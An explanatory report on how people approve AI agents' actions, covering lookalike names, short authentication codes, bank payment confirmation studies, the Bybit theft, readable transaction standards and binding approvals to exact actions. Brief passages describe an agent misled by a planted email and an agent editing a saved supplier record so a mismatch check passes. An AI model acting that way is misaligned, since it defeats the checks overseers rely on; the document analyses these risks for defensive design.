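Chrome also shows a full-page warning, similar to what Thompson and colleagues recommend, when a domain has the same skeleton as one of the 500 most popular domains or a site the person has used recently. So someone who often visits Alder Paper's website would get some protection against an imitation, even though the supplier isn't famous. Chrome skips the warning for sites the person already uses a fair amount.

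An approver may not get that protection. An agent working in a remote browser might not have the user's browsing history, so it would have no record of Alder Paper to compare with. A prompt in a terminal or chat window may not apply the browser's rules. These are inferences from how Chrome works, and whether they hold depends on how each company builds its agent.

### Automatic warnings about similar names

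Software can compare a name with thousands of others, which no approver could do from memory. Some registries already run such checks. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) says that crates.io, the Rust package registry, uses a tool called typomania to detect lookalikes. It also describes a tool that generates possible lookalikes of a name and checks which exist. For the popular npm package `lodash`, this second tool found `lodas`, `lodah` and `1odash`.

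Lookalike package names are hard to flag without false alarms because many harmless packages have similar names. *SpellBound* (2020) calls the definition of typosquatting highly subjective. Its detector uses spelling and download counts to find packages that resemble popular ones but have suspicious patterns of use. It had a false-positive rate of 0.5% and caught a real attack on npm during testing.

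Even a 0.5% false alarm rate could be a nuisance, because installing one package often installs its dependencies too, sometimes hundreds of them. If the rate applied to each package separately, installing 200 packages would cause one false alarm on average.

The rules by Neupane and colleagues flagged 210,741 of about 1.73 million less popular npm packages, so a warning based on all the rules would appear for roughly one in eight of them. The rules flagged only one in 114,470 of the pairs of names compared, but the rate per package matters more for warnings because people install individual packages. Databases of malicious software listed only 168 of the flagged packages, or about one in 1,250. That is three times the rate among unflagged packages, but an approver who saw these warnings would almost always be looking at a harmless package.

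Using fewer rules makes the warnings much rarer. The rules for reordered words, different grammar and regional spelling together flagged 4,216 pairs, so they would raise a warning for at most 0.24% of the less popular packages. Raters found 77% of a sample of these pairs at least potentially confusing. But these three rules would miss most of the attacks in the researchers' own collection, where separators and missing prefixes were far more common. Neupane and colleagues recommend using their rules for warnings, not for blocking packages.

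Jiang's detector also uses a package's metadata, the information published alongside it, to recognise harmless packages. This cut the false-positive rate from 77% to 13%. These are presumably percentages of warnings, since a tool that flagged 77% of all harmless packages would be useless, so they can't be compared with *SpellBound*'s 0.5%. Security analysts at a company that uses the detector have confirmed that 301 of the packages it found were real attacks. Unlike most approvers, these analysts investigate suspicious packages for a living.

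All these checks work best when the right name is popular, and are less likely to help with a small firm's domain or a little-used package. An invented name may not resemble a popular one.

### A request to install a package

Suppose the firm that buys from Alder Paper wants its agent to read PDF invoices. The agent asks to install an npm package, and the prompt shows the command with a short description, such as "Install PDF reader". None of the experiments here tested this kind of approval, so what follows is inference.

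The firm's approver is probably a bookkeeper who has never heard of any npm package, whereas participants in the experiment by Reynolds and colleagues knew the companies that the misleading addresses imitated. Someone who doesn't remember the right name can't compare it with the one displayed, and making the displayed name larger or bolder won't help. A programmer would do better, but might still accept a name with its words in the wrong order.

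The prompt could show how many downloads a package has and how many other packages depend on it. SLSA (2024), a project that publishes guidance on software supply chains, discusses showing developers these figures, but warns that people may make mistakes because they are tired or hurried, lack security expertise, or misread the figures. A low download count could still make a bookkeeper ask someone else, but many good packages have few downloads.

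A warning that names the similar, more popular package would probably help more, because the approver would no longer have to know that name already or spot the difference. They would still have to decide which package the agent should install, and a bookkeeper might have to ask a programmer. The absence of a warning is only weak evidence that the name is right, especially when a model may have made it up.

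Even if the name is correct, installing the package may bring in many others that aren't listed in the command. Any of them could be a lookalike that another programmer chose by mistake, and the approver can't catch that by reading the prompt.

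## Random spot checks and comparison by machine

Reading more carefully won't help a bookkeeper find a lookalike package among hundreds of dependencies. Many other near-duplicates fool approvers because an attacker can guess which characters the approver will read and match only those. If the approver's device chose the characters at random, the attacker couldn't guess them.

### Letting the device choose where to look

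Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell (gmaxwell) proposes a code that users compare through random spot checks. A program expands the data to 1,024 bits and shows them as 204 characters in 12 staggered rows of 17, so that each character away from the edges forms a hexagon with its six neighbours. Each time the code appears, the user's device highlights three hexagons at random, and the user compares at least those characters with the same places in the other copy. The choice of hexagons must not depend on the code, or an attacker could predict which characters would be highlighted.

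Maxwell puts the security of this check at roughly 126 bits, which would require six bits per character. His alphabet has 32 characters, which carry five bits each, so the 21 highlighted characters carry 105 bits. The difference hardly matters, since nobody can make 2^105 tries either. More importantly, both figures assume that a wrong code matches the right one only by luck. An attacker who has matched part of the grid gets through whenever all three hexagons fall in that part, so the real odds depend on how much searching the attacker can do.

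Expanding the data matters as much as choosing at random. If a device just highlighted three random digits of the account number on the Alder Paper payment, it would miss both swapped digits in 120 of the 220 possible choices, or 55% of the time. In Maxwell's design, the swap changes the whole grid, so any three hexagons would almost certainly reveal it.

Maxwell also wants the grid to take as long to compute as users with slow devices will tolerate, to slow an attacker's search. The program can mix in the date so that a near match soon expires, but then nobody could print the code on an invoice for later use. The alphabet has no vowels because a visible word might draw people's eyes to the same spot every time. His sample grids use 16 capital and 16 small letters, so anyone reading a hexagon over the phone would have to say which letters were capitals.

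Nobody appears to have tested the design on users. Comparing the copies might take ten seconds or more, since people in earlier experiments needed about that long to compare 23 Base32 characters in a single row, without having to find their place in a grid. Highlighting attracts the eye, at least for domain names, but a test would have to show whether people find the same hexagon in the other copy and whether they keep comparing after the first one matches.

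Participants in a 2014 mailing-list exchange discussed a related idea, a program that blurs most of a code and asks the user to check it one part at a time. Gillmor (2014), in *between fingerprint transcription and comparison*, liked the idea but feared that users would just learn to click "OK" four times instead of once. The same could happen with three hexagons, because random highlights make a partial check harder to predict but don't ensure that users carry it out.

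As with pictures, the firm's accounting software could draw the second grid from its saved account number, but if it has the right number, it can compare all twelve digits itself. The grid is more useful when the two copies are on devices with no trusted connection between them.

### Giving the attacker one guess

Another approach is to stop the attacker from searching for a match at all. *ZRTP* (Zimmermann, Johnston and Callas, 2011) describes how to do this for encrypted internet calls. The two phones agree on an encryption key by exchanging public values, which each phone computes from its own secret. An attacker who controls the connection could agree on a different key with each phone and relay the conversation while listening. To expose this, both phones display a short code computed from the exchange, and the callers read their codes to each other. If an attacker is relaying the call,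 the codes will normally differ.

Without further protection, the eavesdropper could see both callers' public values first and then try out values of their own until the two codes matched. For a 16-bit code, a few hundred trial values for each phone would probably be enough, since 256 values on each side make 65,536 pairs. ZRTP prevents this search by fixing the order of the messages:

1. The first phone chooses its public value but sends only a fingerprint of the message that will contain it.
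2. The second phone replies with its own public value.
3. The first phone sends the full message. The second phone computes the message's fingerprint and, if it doesn't match the one from step 1, alerts the user and ends the exchange.
4. Both phones compute the short code, and the callers compare it aloud.

The fingerprint in step 1, called a commitment, doesn't reveal the public value but prevents the first phone from changing it later. An eavesdropper must therefore choose both of their own values before learning either caller's, and has to accept whatever codes result. With a 16-bit code, they have one chance in 65,536 of escaping detection. Zimmermann and colleagues say that without the commitment, the code would have to be much longer, which users wouldn't accept.

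*Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* (Vaudenay, 2005) applied the idea to messages of any kind. Suppose Alder Paper's computer sends the firm an account number openly, together with a commitment to both the number and a random string of bits. The firm's computer replies with its own random string, and Alder Paper's computer then reveals the first string. Each computer combines the two strings by writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Someone at Alder Paper reads the result out over the telephone, and the firm checks it against its own screen.

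This code is random, so the same account number gives a different code every time, and an attacker can't prepare a match in advance. Vaudenay proved that a practical attacker with one attempt at a k-bit code succeeds with probability at most about 2^-k. More attempts raise that probability, so the code must be longer if people run the exchange more often. The table shows his examples. In the network of a million devices, each device runs the exchange about a thousand times.

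| Live exchange | Accepted risk | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two devices, three attempts | 3 in 10,000 | 15 |
| Network of a million devices, risk to one chosen user | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| Network of a million devices, risk of any success | 1 in 1,000 | 68 |

Fifteen bits fit in five digits. Vaudenay says that an ordinary fingerprint, sent with no reply from the other side, needs at least 160 bits, or about half that with a more advanced method. *Security without Trusted Third Parties* (2025) builds on Vaudenay's model and gives 20 bits as an example length.

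### What a short code still asks of people

A commitment also stops an attacker from picking a lookalike code, so any wrong code people see is effectively random. Of the 100,000 possible five-digit codes, 45 differ from the right one in a single digit, and at most four differ by a swap of neighbouring digits. Even someone who accepted all of these would let an attack through only about once in 2,000 attempts. Someone who read only the first two digits would miss one attack in a hundred, but the attacker could do nothing to improve those odds.

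The relevant results from Hsiao and colleagues are therefore those for identical and obviously different pairs, which people judged correctly at least 94% of the time. Some of the errors must have been false rejections, but even a false acceptance rate of 1% would be hundreds of times the 1-in-65,536 chance of a 16-bit code matching by accident. A longer code would then barely help, because most successful attacks would rely on people accepting codes that plainly differed.

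Vaudenay's proof also assumes that an attacker can delay, block or replay the code but can't alter it or pretend to be the sender. He suggests giving the code in a telephone call or voicemail, in a voice the recipient knows. That assumption was safer in 2005 than it is now that software can imitate voices.

The software must also carry out the steps correctly. *Wiretapping End-to-End Encrypted VoIP Calls* (2017) reports tests of the most common apps that use ZRTP. The researchers found a critical flaw that allowed wiretapping even when callers compared their codes correctly. The codes still matched, so comparing them more carefully would not have helped.

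### Why a stored account number is different

Commitments work when two devices are in contact and both contribute something new to the exchange. Both conditions would hold when an approver's phone is paired with the computer that runs an agent, or when a supplier sends its bank details while someone there is on the telephone. These sources report no tests of either use with agents.

Such an exchange doesn't work with an account number printed on an invoice. The bank assigned the number years ago, the attacker may already know it, and the firm can pay it without any reply from Alder Paper's computer. The exchange doesn't work with an Ethereum address either, because an attacker can spend weeks generating lookalikes before the victim makes a payment, and a later commitment can't undo that search.

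Vaudenay intended people to use the exchange once to confirm a key, which their computers would then rely on for later messages. A firm could similarly check an account number carefully once, save it, and leave later comparisons to software.

### Picking the right code from several

Some designs leave the comparison to a person but make it harder to approve without looking. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, some participants saw two codes and pressed "Same" or "Different". Others saw one code on a business card and had to find it among several on the screen, or choose "Not shown". Pressing "Same" every time gives the right answer whenever there is no attack, but choosing from a list requires at least a brief look at the codes.

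Tan and colleagues describe picking from a list as "seemingly effective" but report that it performed poorly. Cranor lists it as the worse of the two methods.

A likely reason is that picking the closest code is easier than checking whether two codes are identical. In the 29 checks without an attack, the right code was presumably on the list and usually easy to find. If the codes are hexadecimal, an unrelated one matches the first two characters of the right one only once in 256 times, so people can choose correctly again and again after reading two or three characters. When an attack replaces the right code with a near-duplicate, the same habit leads them to choose the near-duplicate, because it looks much more like the code on the business card than anything else on the list does. Only someone who reads further will discover that the correct answer is "Not shown".

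An approval prompt that listed several bank accounts and asked which one belonged to Alder Paper might well have the same weakness. It could stop an approver from pressing "Allow" without looking, but if the right account were missing from the list, the one with the swapped digits would look the obvious choice.

### Scanning and typing

Scanning lets a device do the comparison. WhatsApp and Signal, for example, can show a security code as a QR code for the other person to scan. Their phone compares the whole security code, so its length no longer matters, and a near-duplicate fails like any other mismatch.

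Scanning a barcode removes mistakes in the comparison, but the result is reliable only if the reference is. The two people therefore have to be together or have some other trustworthy way to exchange the barcode. A phone can scan a barcode on a forged invoice, and a person looking at the barcode can't tell which account it contains.

The approver could instead type the code from the reference and let the computer compare it. Vaudenay describes someone in an airport lounge reading a short code from a printer's display and typing it into a laptop, so that the laptop can trust the printer's key. A mistyped digit normally makes the comparison fail, so most careless slips lead to false rejections. For Alder Paper, the approver would have to type twelve digits from an old invoice. The check would be worthless if they copied the digits from the approval prompt to save time, because the numbers would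 then always match.

### Matching against a saved list

For a supplier the firm already pays, the accounting software can check the account number without anyone scanning or typing it. It compares the account in the proposed payment with the one saved for Alder Paper, and 6093 2174 8852 fails because two digits differ. The same comparison would catch a changed character in the middle of an Ethereum address or a Cyrillic letter in a domain name. As long as the saved entry is right and the software works, exact matching catches every near-duplicate of a known target.

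People already rely on comparison by machine when they log in to remote computers. Cipriani switched on the picture that OpenSSH draws of each server's key, but he almost never looks at it, because OpenSSH warns him when a key has changed. His computer has the earlier key and can compare every character, so the picture adds little for servers he has used before.

ZRTP does something similar for calls. After the first call, each phone saves a secret from it and uses that secret in the next one. If the saved secrets match, the callers get reasonable protection even if they are "too lazy to bother" with the short codes, as Zimmermann and colleagues put it. The protection depends on the first call, because an eavesdropper on that call could have set up a shared secret with each phone.

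A list works only if the software makes the right comparison. It has to compare the account with the entry for Alder Paper, because an agent might have picked an account that is on the list but belongs to a different supplier. Designers also have to decide which differences the software should ignore. Ignoring spaces and hyphens in an account number avoids false rejections, but ignoring them in package names would make the software treat `active-support` and `activesupport` as the same package, and attackers have often relied on changes like this.

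A computer that matches only the beginning of an item is still doing a partial check. Claude Code, for example, has an option to stop asking about commands that begin the same way. An exact match would allow only the command the approver had already seen, but it would produce more prompts, since an agent rarely repeats a command exactly.

Programmers use exact matching for packages too. Tools such as npm can record the version and fingerprint of every package a project installs, including those the programmer never named. On later installations, they can reject anything that differs from the record. For the firm's invoice reader, this would prevent somebody from quietly replacing one of the hundreds of dependencies, but it wouldn't show whether the first installation had included a lookalike.

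### New entries and control of the list

People still have to review the cases where exact matching finds no saved entry or a mismatch, such as a new supplier or an existing one that has changed banks. Software can flag a new name that closely resembles a saved one, but it can't verify that a message about a new bank account is genuine.

A mismatch in ZRTP is just as ambiguous. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that someone may be attacking the call, or one phone may have lost its saved secret, perhaps because its owner restored an old backup. The app must warn the user and ask them to compare the short code aloud with the other caller. Until they do, it repeats the warning on every call and doesn't update the saved secret.

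People who see such a warning may not make the check. Automatic matching helped users while their server keys stayed the same, but only a person could verify a changed key, and as far as Gutmann could find out, nobody did. The firm's approver might be more likely to check a changed bank account, since money would be at stake and there would be a supplier to ring, but no study here measured that.

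Anyone who can change the list can change what the software accepts. If the agent updates supplier records, it could respond to a mismatch by changing the saved number to match, and the next comparison would succeed. ZRTP's rule against updating the secret too early prevents the equivalent mistake. Changing a saved account would need approval at least as careful as a payment does, because one wrong entry affects every later payment to that supplier.

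The victims of address poisoning relied on their own transaction history, which strangers could add to. A list that only the owner could edit would have been a much better reference, provided they had entered the right address in it.

The same applies to Alder Paper's first payment. If the approver had saved 6093 2174 8852 by mistake, the software would accept that number every month. It would raise an alarm only when somebody tried to pay the real account, and the approver would then have to work out that the saved number was wrong.

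## Whether the summary describes the action that will run

A saved list can confirm that the account on the screen belongs to Alder Paper, but the money goes to the account in the payment order, so the summary also has to match the order.

An action summary is faithful if the renderer computes it from the exact data that will run, it leaves out nothing that would change the approver's answer, and the approval is valid only for that data. Suppose the agent prepares a monthly payment of $2,150, and the prompt shows the right account and amount but doesn't mention that the payment repeats. The summary isn't faithful, even though everything on the screen is true.

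Software can make sure that the summary comes from the right data and that the approval covers only that data. Deciding what the summary should include is harder, because it depends on what the approver cares about. A bookkeeper would want to know about the repetition, but probably not which server will send the order.

The idea predates AI agents. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its chief technology officer, Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. The phrase applies to digital signatures, which are codes computed from a document and a secret key. Others can use a signature to check who signed the document and whether it has changed since. The phrase means that signers should be able to trust the text on the screen and should be unable to sign a document that someone has tampered with.

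In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues say the phrase "what you see is what you sign" is "intrinsically wrong" because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of the possible ways to display them. For instance, a contract with a date that updates itself can read differently next month although its bits and signature are the same. One remedy is to protect the display rules too. In *What You See Is What You Sign*, Scheibelhofer describes a viewer for XML (a structured text format) that uses signed schemas and stylesheets, the files that define a document's structure and appearance. Altering those files would invalidate their signatures.

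### Actions that are hard to show

Some characters, such as zero-width spaces, are invisible on a screen. If a renderer copies them straight into the approval prompt, even a careful approver can't see everything in it. The renderer can print a visible code in place of each one, much as Chrome does for domain names with lookalike letters.

Long content is a problem even when every character is visible. Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024) warn in *ERC-7730*, a draft standard for displaying Ethereum transactions, that very long values can push critical information off the screen. The draft also lets each device decide how to shorten an address, so a display that follows the draft may still hide the middle of the address. A renderer can at least mark where it has cut text and let approvers open the rest, but then the summary is complete only for those who do.

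A short command can have effects that aren't visible in its text. The description "Run the test suite" in the Claude Code prompt is accurate, but `npm test` runs whatever commands the project's settings file lists under "test", and that file isn't on the screen. The renderer could show those commands, but they may start further programs, and no general method can determine everything a program will do. Limiting the command and telling the approver the limits may be more useful. An approver who knows that a command can't use the network or change anything outside one folder can partly judge the worst case without understanding the command.

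The action can also change after the approver has answered. A hotel may raise its price, or another program may edit a file that the agent is about to send. Showing the summary again just before the action leaves less time for such a change but doesn't rule it out. To rule it out, the software has to check that what it is about to run is what the approver saw.

### Bank customers who confirm altered payments

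Some banks text customers the details of a payment and a one-time code. The customer checks the details and types the code into the bank's website to confirm. This protects against malware on the customer's computer that shows the intended account but sends the bank a different one. The text comes from the bank and shows the payment it is about to make, so it is a faithful summary of the account and amount as long as nobody has tampered with the phone.

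*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people notice when the account in the message is wrong. The first two rows of the table show its results. The other rows come from *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016), which simulated a small device that displays each payment as the bank received it. One version of the device also reads the details aloud.

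| Study | People | Digits changed | Display | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlZomai | 92 in all | Half | Text message | 21% |
| AlZomai | 92 in all | One of eight | Text message | 61% |
| Alhanahnah, students | 10 | One | Screen | 70% |
| Alhanahnah, students | Same 10 | One | Screen and speech | 40% |
| Alhanahnah, online | 192 | From one upwards | Screen | 88% |
| Alhanahnah, online | 221 | From one upwards | Screen and speech | 67% |

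The participants had to allow or refuse a payment from a summary, which is very close to what the firm's approver does. But they weren't approving an agent's actions, and they had entered the account number themselves a little earlier. An approver seeing an account number the agent chose for the first time may do worse.

AlZomai's two rates suggest that some people compared only some of the digits and others compared none. Suppose people compared nothing in a fifth of the confirmations, and in the rest compared four of the eight digits, chosen at random. They would then miss 21% of the payments with half the digits changed and 60% of those with one digit changed, almost exactly the rates in the study. Other mixtures could fit as well, and people don't choose digits at random. But if everyone had compared three random digits, they would have missed 63% of the one-digit changes and only 7%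 of the four-digit changes, so some people probably weren't comparing anything.

Alhanahnah and Chadwick note that a thief would have to be very lucky or devious to get an account only one digit away from the right one, so the half-changed number is the more realistic attack on a bank account. The one-digit change is closer to an agent's copying error.

The newer results are weaker evidence. All ten students used the silent version first, so they had more practice by the time they heard the details aloud, and three people account for the difference. The online trial received 2,249 submissions, but the researchers could use only 413. Many people hadn't followed the instructions, and others had refused every payment, apparently to finish sooner. The researchers think many of those who remained had approved everything without checking.

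Speech did better in every online group except the first, presumably the one with a single changed digit. Speech had seemed to help the students in that same case. It may make people more alert to a plainly wrong payment, but it hasn't been shown to help them notice a near-duplicate.

Alhanahnah and Chadwick prefer a device that many German banks already used. The customer retypes some or all of the payment details into the device, which computes a code from them. If the bank received different details, the code doesn't match and the bank cancels the payment. A typing mistake therefore causes a valid payment to be rejected, whereas a careless customer who only has to press "accept" lets an altered payment through.

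AlZomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang later proposed having the phone make the comparison, in *Display Security for Online Transactions*. The customer photographs the payment on the computer screen, and the phone compares the photograph with the bank's message. The phone read the details correctly in 49 of 60 attempts. The researchers argue that an attacker would have to control both the computer and the phone. But malware that controls the screen could display the wrong account when the customer takes the photograph, and the phone would then find a match. The method would help even less with an agent that had chosen the wrong account, because the screen and the bank's message would both show that account from the start.

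Attackers have also controlled both devices. In the Eurograbber thefts of 2012, according to Alhanahnah and Chadwick, malware infected customers' computers and then their phones, where it intercepted the confirmation codes. The thieves took more than €36 million from 30,000 customers, who did not know there was anything to confirm.

### The EU rule on payment codes

EU law requires banks to tie a payment code to the payment's amount and payee. This "dynamic linking" rule is in Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) and applies when a bank has to confirm a customer's identity with at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the information it displays to the payer from tampering, and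 under Article 4 it may accept each code only once.

This comes close to requiring a faithful summary, but only of the amount and the payee. It also can't correct a mistake made before the bank receives the order. In the attack AlZomai's team simulated, the bank receives the thief's account number and ties the code to it, as the rule requires. The customer's only protection is to notice the wrong number in the message.

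The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows the code to include a meaningful part of the account number or none of it, as long as the code meets the other requirements. The question came up because some security devices accept only digits, while European account numbers often contain letters. If a bank computed the code from the last four digits alone, Alder Paper's real account and the one with the swapped digits would give the same code. The bank would then need another way to catch the change, such as storing the full order on its own server and accepting the code only for that order.

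A business often pays many suppliers at once, and the authentication code must then be specific to the total and to every payee. According to the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, payers should be able to check the list of payees, but they don't have to. An approver could therefore confirm sixty payments after reading only the total. Nobody could alter the payments afterwards, but one of them could already have been wrong when the approver confirmed it.

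The regulation also lets banks skip the code for some payments of up to €30 and for payments to anyone on the payer's list of trusted beneficiaries. Banks must apply the full procedure whenever the payer creates or changes that list. Some payment systems for businesses are also exempt if the authorities consider them at least as secure, so the rule might not cover a firm like the one that pays Alder Paper even if it were in the EU.

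The EU is revising the laws behind these rules. In April 2026, the member states' ambassadors approved a package that includes a new payment services regulation and covers strong authentication, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was making a routine transfer of ether, Ethereum's currency, out of a cold wallet, which exchanges use for long-term storage. Several employees had to sign the transfer. They used Safe{Wallet}, another company's service, which showed them each transaction on a web page.

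The page did not show the employees what they were signing. Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025) quotes Bybit as saying that the attack "masked the signing interface", so that it displayed the correct address while the transaction altered the wallet's smart contract. This contract, a program stored on the ledger, controlled who could move the money. Once the employees had signed, the attackers controlled the wallet and took more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion according to Bybit's notice in Mondo Visione's *Bybit Incident Update* (2025).

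The attackers had got in through Safe{Wallet}. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they tricked one of its developers earlier that month, took over his workstation and stole temporary keys to the company's cloud account. They worked during his normal hours to avoid notice. CTech reports that investigators from the security firm Sygnia found the attackers had injected malicious code that changed the transaction details during signing. A statement from the Safe{Wallet} team (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025) also traces the attack to a developer's compromised machine and attributes it to Lazarus, a North Korean state-sponsored group. Outside researchers found no weaknesses in the service's smart contracts or source code.

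The renderer had failed, but each signature was valid for exactly the data that ran. An employee who compared every character of the address on the web page would have found nothing wrong. Requiring several signers didn't help, since they all relied on the same service to show them what they were signing. Automatic monitoring can also miss such attacks. Vanunu, whom Communications of the ACM interviewed about the theft, points out that when attackers get in through deception, their transactions may look normal to software that searches for unusual patterns.

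A separate signing device is harder to deceive because it can display the data it is about to sign instead of relying on a web page. However, Bruikman (2026) says in *Clear Signing*, an Ethereum Foundation announcement, that users often see this data in a form that is accurate but hard to interpret without technical expertise. Approving a transaction without understanding it is called blind signing, and Bruikman lists the Bybit theft among the losses it has contributed to.

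### Readable transactions and who describes them

ERC-7730 is an attempt to make the data on such devices readable. Ledger, which makes signing devices, started it. A group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched it as an open standard in May 2026, though the specification is still a draft.

An Ethereum transaction that calls a smart contract contains the contract's address, a short code for the function, and the function's inputs. A payment of 2,150 USDT, a dollar stablecoin, contains the number 2,150,000,000, because the contract counts in millionths of a dollar. Under ERC-7730, someone writes a description file that gives the contract's address, a plain name for each function, and the way to display each input. The wallet checks that the file applies to the contract and function being called, then fills in a template such as "Send {value} to {to}", and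 the user reads "Send 100 USDT to cyberdrk.eth". If no description fits, the wallet should label the function as unknown and show the raw inputs.

A device that correctly described the call might have shown Bybit's employees that they weren't approving a routine transfer. The device would have had to generate the description itself, because a compromised web page could display a false one.

The user now has to trust whoever wrote the description. Castillo and colleagues expect this to be the app's own developers, who know best what their contract does. But anyone can contribute a description, and a dishonest developer could describe a harmful function as a harmless one. An honest mistake could also mislead the user. If a description gave USDT nine decimal places instead of six, the 2,150 payment would appear as 2.15.

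A public registry, originally controlled by Ledger and now by the Ethereum organisation, stores the descriptions. Sourcify, a project that verifies the source code of smart contracts, stresses in its *Introduction to ERC-7730* that being in the registry doesn't make a description safe or approved. Instead, auditors, wallet makers and others can sign statements that a description faithfully represents its contract, and each wallet chooses whose statements to accept. The security firm Cyfrin has published a first round of these statements. *ERC-8283*, a proposal to move the registry onto the Ethereum blockchain, would keep the same arrangement. Few users will examine the statements, so in practice most are trusting their wallet maker's choice of auditors.

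Besides the template, users rely on the names the wallet looks up for tokens and for the people or companies behind addresses. Castillo and colleagues warn that a malicious or compromised source could supply a misleading name, and they recommend also showing the full address in some form. This guards against a false name, but the user then has to compare 40 characters.

A description can also go out of date. Many contracts let their owners replace the code behind an unchanged address, and the draft asks developers to update the description when they do. A participant in *EIP-7730*, an online discussion of the standard, worries about attackers taking over contracts that are already in the registry. Withdrawing the auditors' approval would make the wallet stop showing a readable summary, but users may then sign without one, as they often do for contracts that have no description. The participant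 suggests a separate status for entries removed as malicious, so that wallets could distinguish a dangerous contract from one that nobody has described.

### Summaries by the agent, a second model or a fixed renderer

ERC-7730 wallets are fixed renderers. They apply the same rules every time and involve no language model, so the same data always gives the same summary. Testers can try them on unusual values and correct the rules. However, somebody has to write rules for every kind of action. This is feasible for payments, which all have an amount and a payee, but much harder for shell commands. Sourcify says even ERC-7730 can't handle everything, because wallets need to be simple and isolated and so can't run descriptions that are full programs. It guesses that the standard might cover 99% of cases.

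An agent can describe any action and explain the reason for it. "Pay Alder Paper for the March delivery" is more useful to a bookkeeper than a list of fields. But the agent bases its description on its own understanding of the task, which may be wrong. If it has taken a false account number from a planted email, its description will probably present that number as Alder Paper's. It might also copy the right account number from the invoice into the description but put the wrong one in the payment order. The approver would then see a correct number that has no effect on where the money goes.

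A second model can write the summary from the final payment order, without seeing the emails that misled the agent. That removes one source of error, and the second model might detect that the order doesn't match the request. It can still misread a number or leave out something important. If the action is itself an email or a document, the second model also reads any text planted in it. If both models come from the same company, they may well make the same mistakes.

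No published study seems to compare the error rates of the three approaches on the same set of agent actions. The measurements from 2025 and 2026 provide only indirect evidence. For example, most models in *Refusing the Impossible* treated a nonexistent package as real, which suggests that a second model won't reliably correct the first one's mistake about what a command installs. Researchers have also shown that the approval dialogs of coding agents can be manipulated.

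The approaches can be combined, as in the Claude Code prompt, which shows a plain description with the exact command. Castillo and colleagues similarly recommend that wallets show each value separately as well as in the sentence, or at least make the values easy to open. If the wallet can't fill in the sentence properly, it must drop the sentence and show the fields. For Alder Paper, a fixed renderer could show the account and amount from the payment order, and the agent could add the reason for the payment, labelled as its own explanation. The approver might still read only the explanation, but the account and amount would be there to check.

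### Tying an approval to the exact action

Software can use a digest, or fingerprint, to make sure an action doesn't change after approval. The program that will carry out the action first records it in a fixed form, including the account, the amount and anything else that affects the result. It computes a digest of this record, and the renderer produces the summary from the same record. When the approver presses "Allow", the program stores the approval with the digest. Just before acting, it computes the digest again and stops if the two digests differ.

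A person never has to compare these digests, so near-duplicates aren't a problem. With UT Austin's sample quiz, a program can compare all 256 bits of the digest that represents the questions, and would detect a change to a single question. The approver would still need to have read the right questions.

The digest protects only what goes into it. A digest of the words `npm test` stays the same when someone edits the commands that `npm test` runs, unless the record also includes the settings file that defines them. A payment record needs a unique number, or an agent could use one approval to pay the same invoice twice. Including more details also means more interruptions. If the record contains the exact price of a hotel room, a rise of one dollar cancels the approval and the approver has to answer again. Recording a maximum price instead would avoid this, but the approver would be agreeing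 to any price up to that maximum.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, applies this idea to purchases by agents. It centres on the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised. If the user is present, the agent fills a shopping cart and the user signs a cart mandate that fixes the items and the price. Anyone handling the payment can then check that the payment matches the signed cart. If the user won't be present, they sign an intent mandate in advance with conditions such as a price limit, and the agent can buy whatever meets those conditions.

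A cart mandate has the same weak point as the signatures at Bybit. It can prove that the user's key signed a particular cart, but not that the screen showed that cart correctly. With an intent mandate, the user never sees the final purchase, so their protection depends on the mandate's conditions. If the firm signed a similar authorisation for "Alder Paper invoices up to $2,500", a $2,150 payment to 6093 2174 8852 might well satisfy it. If the authorisation also specified Alder's account number, the software would reject that payment without human review.

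## Attention when attacks are rare and prompts are frequent

Even a faithful summary helps only if the approver reads it. On the fortieth payment of the morning, the firm's approver might press "Allow" on account number 6093 2174 8852 because they have never checked account numbers. Or they might have checked carefully in their first week, then less and less after hundreds of similar prompts, which psychologists call habituation. Or they might still look at every number but miss the wrong one because wrong ones are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect.

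An experiment can tell these causes apart. People who don't check accept a completely different item as readily as a near-duplicate. Habituation gets worse as the number of prompts grows, even when the share of wrong ones stays the same, while the prevalence effect depends on that share.

### People who never check

Gutmann (2011), in *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, planned to test lookalike fingerprints at two large organisations and first asked them about fingerprint checks. The support staff knew of no checks, so he dropped the experiment, since there was little point in testing similar fingerprints on people who accepted completely different ones. The true number of checks may not be zero, because a user who only asked a colleague wouldn't appear in the support records.

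Some people don't check because they don't know how. In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, Schröder, Huber and colleagues intercepted the Signal messages of 28 computer science students. All the students noticed a problem because a message failed to send, and their instructions asked them to verify the other person's identity. Four accepted the new key without reading the app's explanation. The other 24 read it, but only seven students compared the keys correctly.

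Of the 21 who failed, 13 believed they had succeeded. Six of these thought accepting the new key was the verification, and four had met their contact or asked him questions instead. At the time, the app displayed two keys without instructions. A more noticeable warning would probably not have helped these students much, because they had already noticed the problem.

Users of agents can also turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31,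 the prompt gave the user too little information.

### Checking less after many prompts

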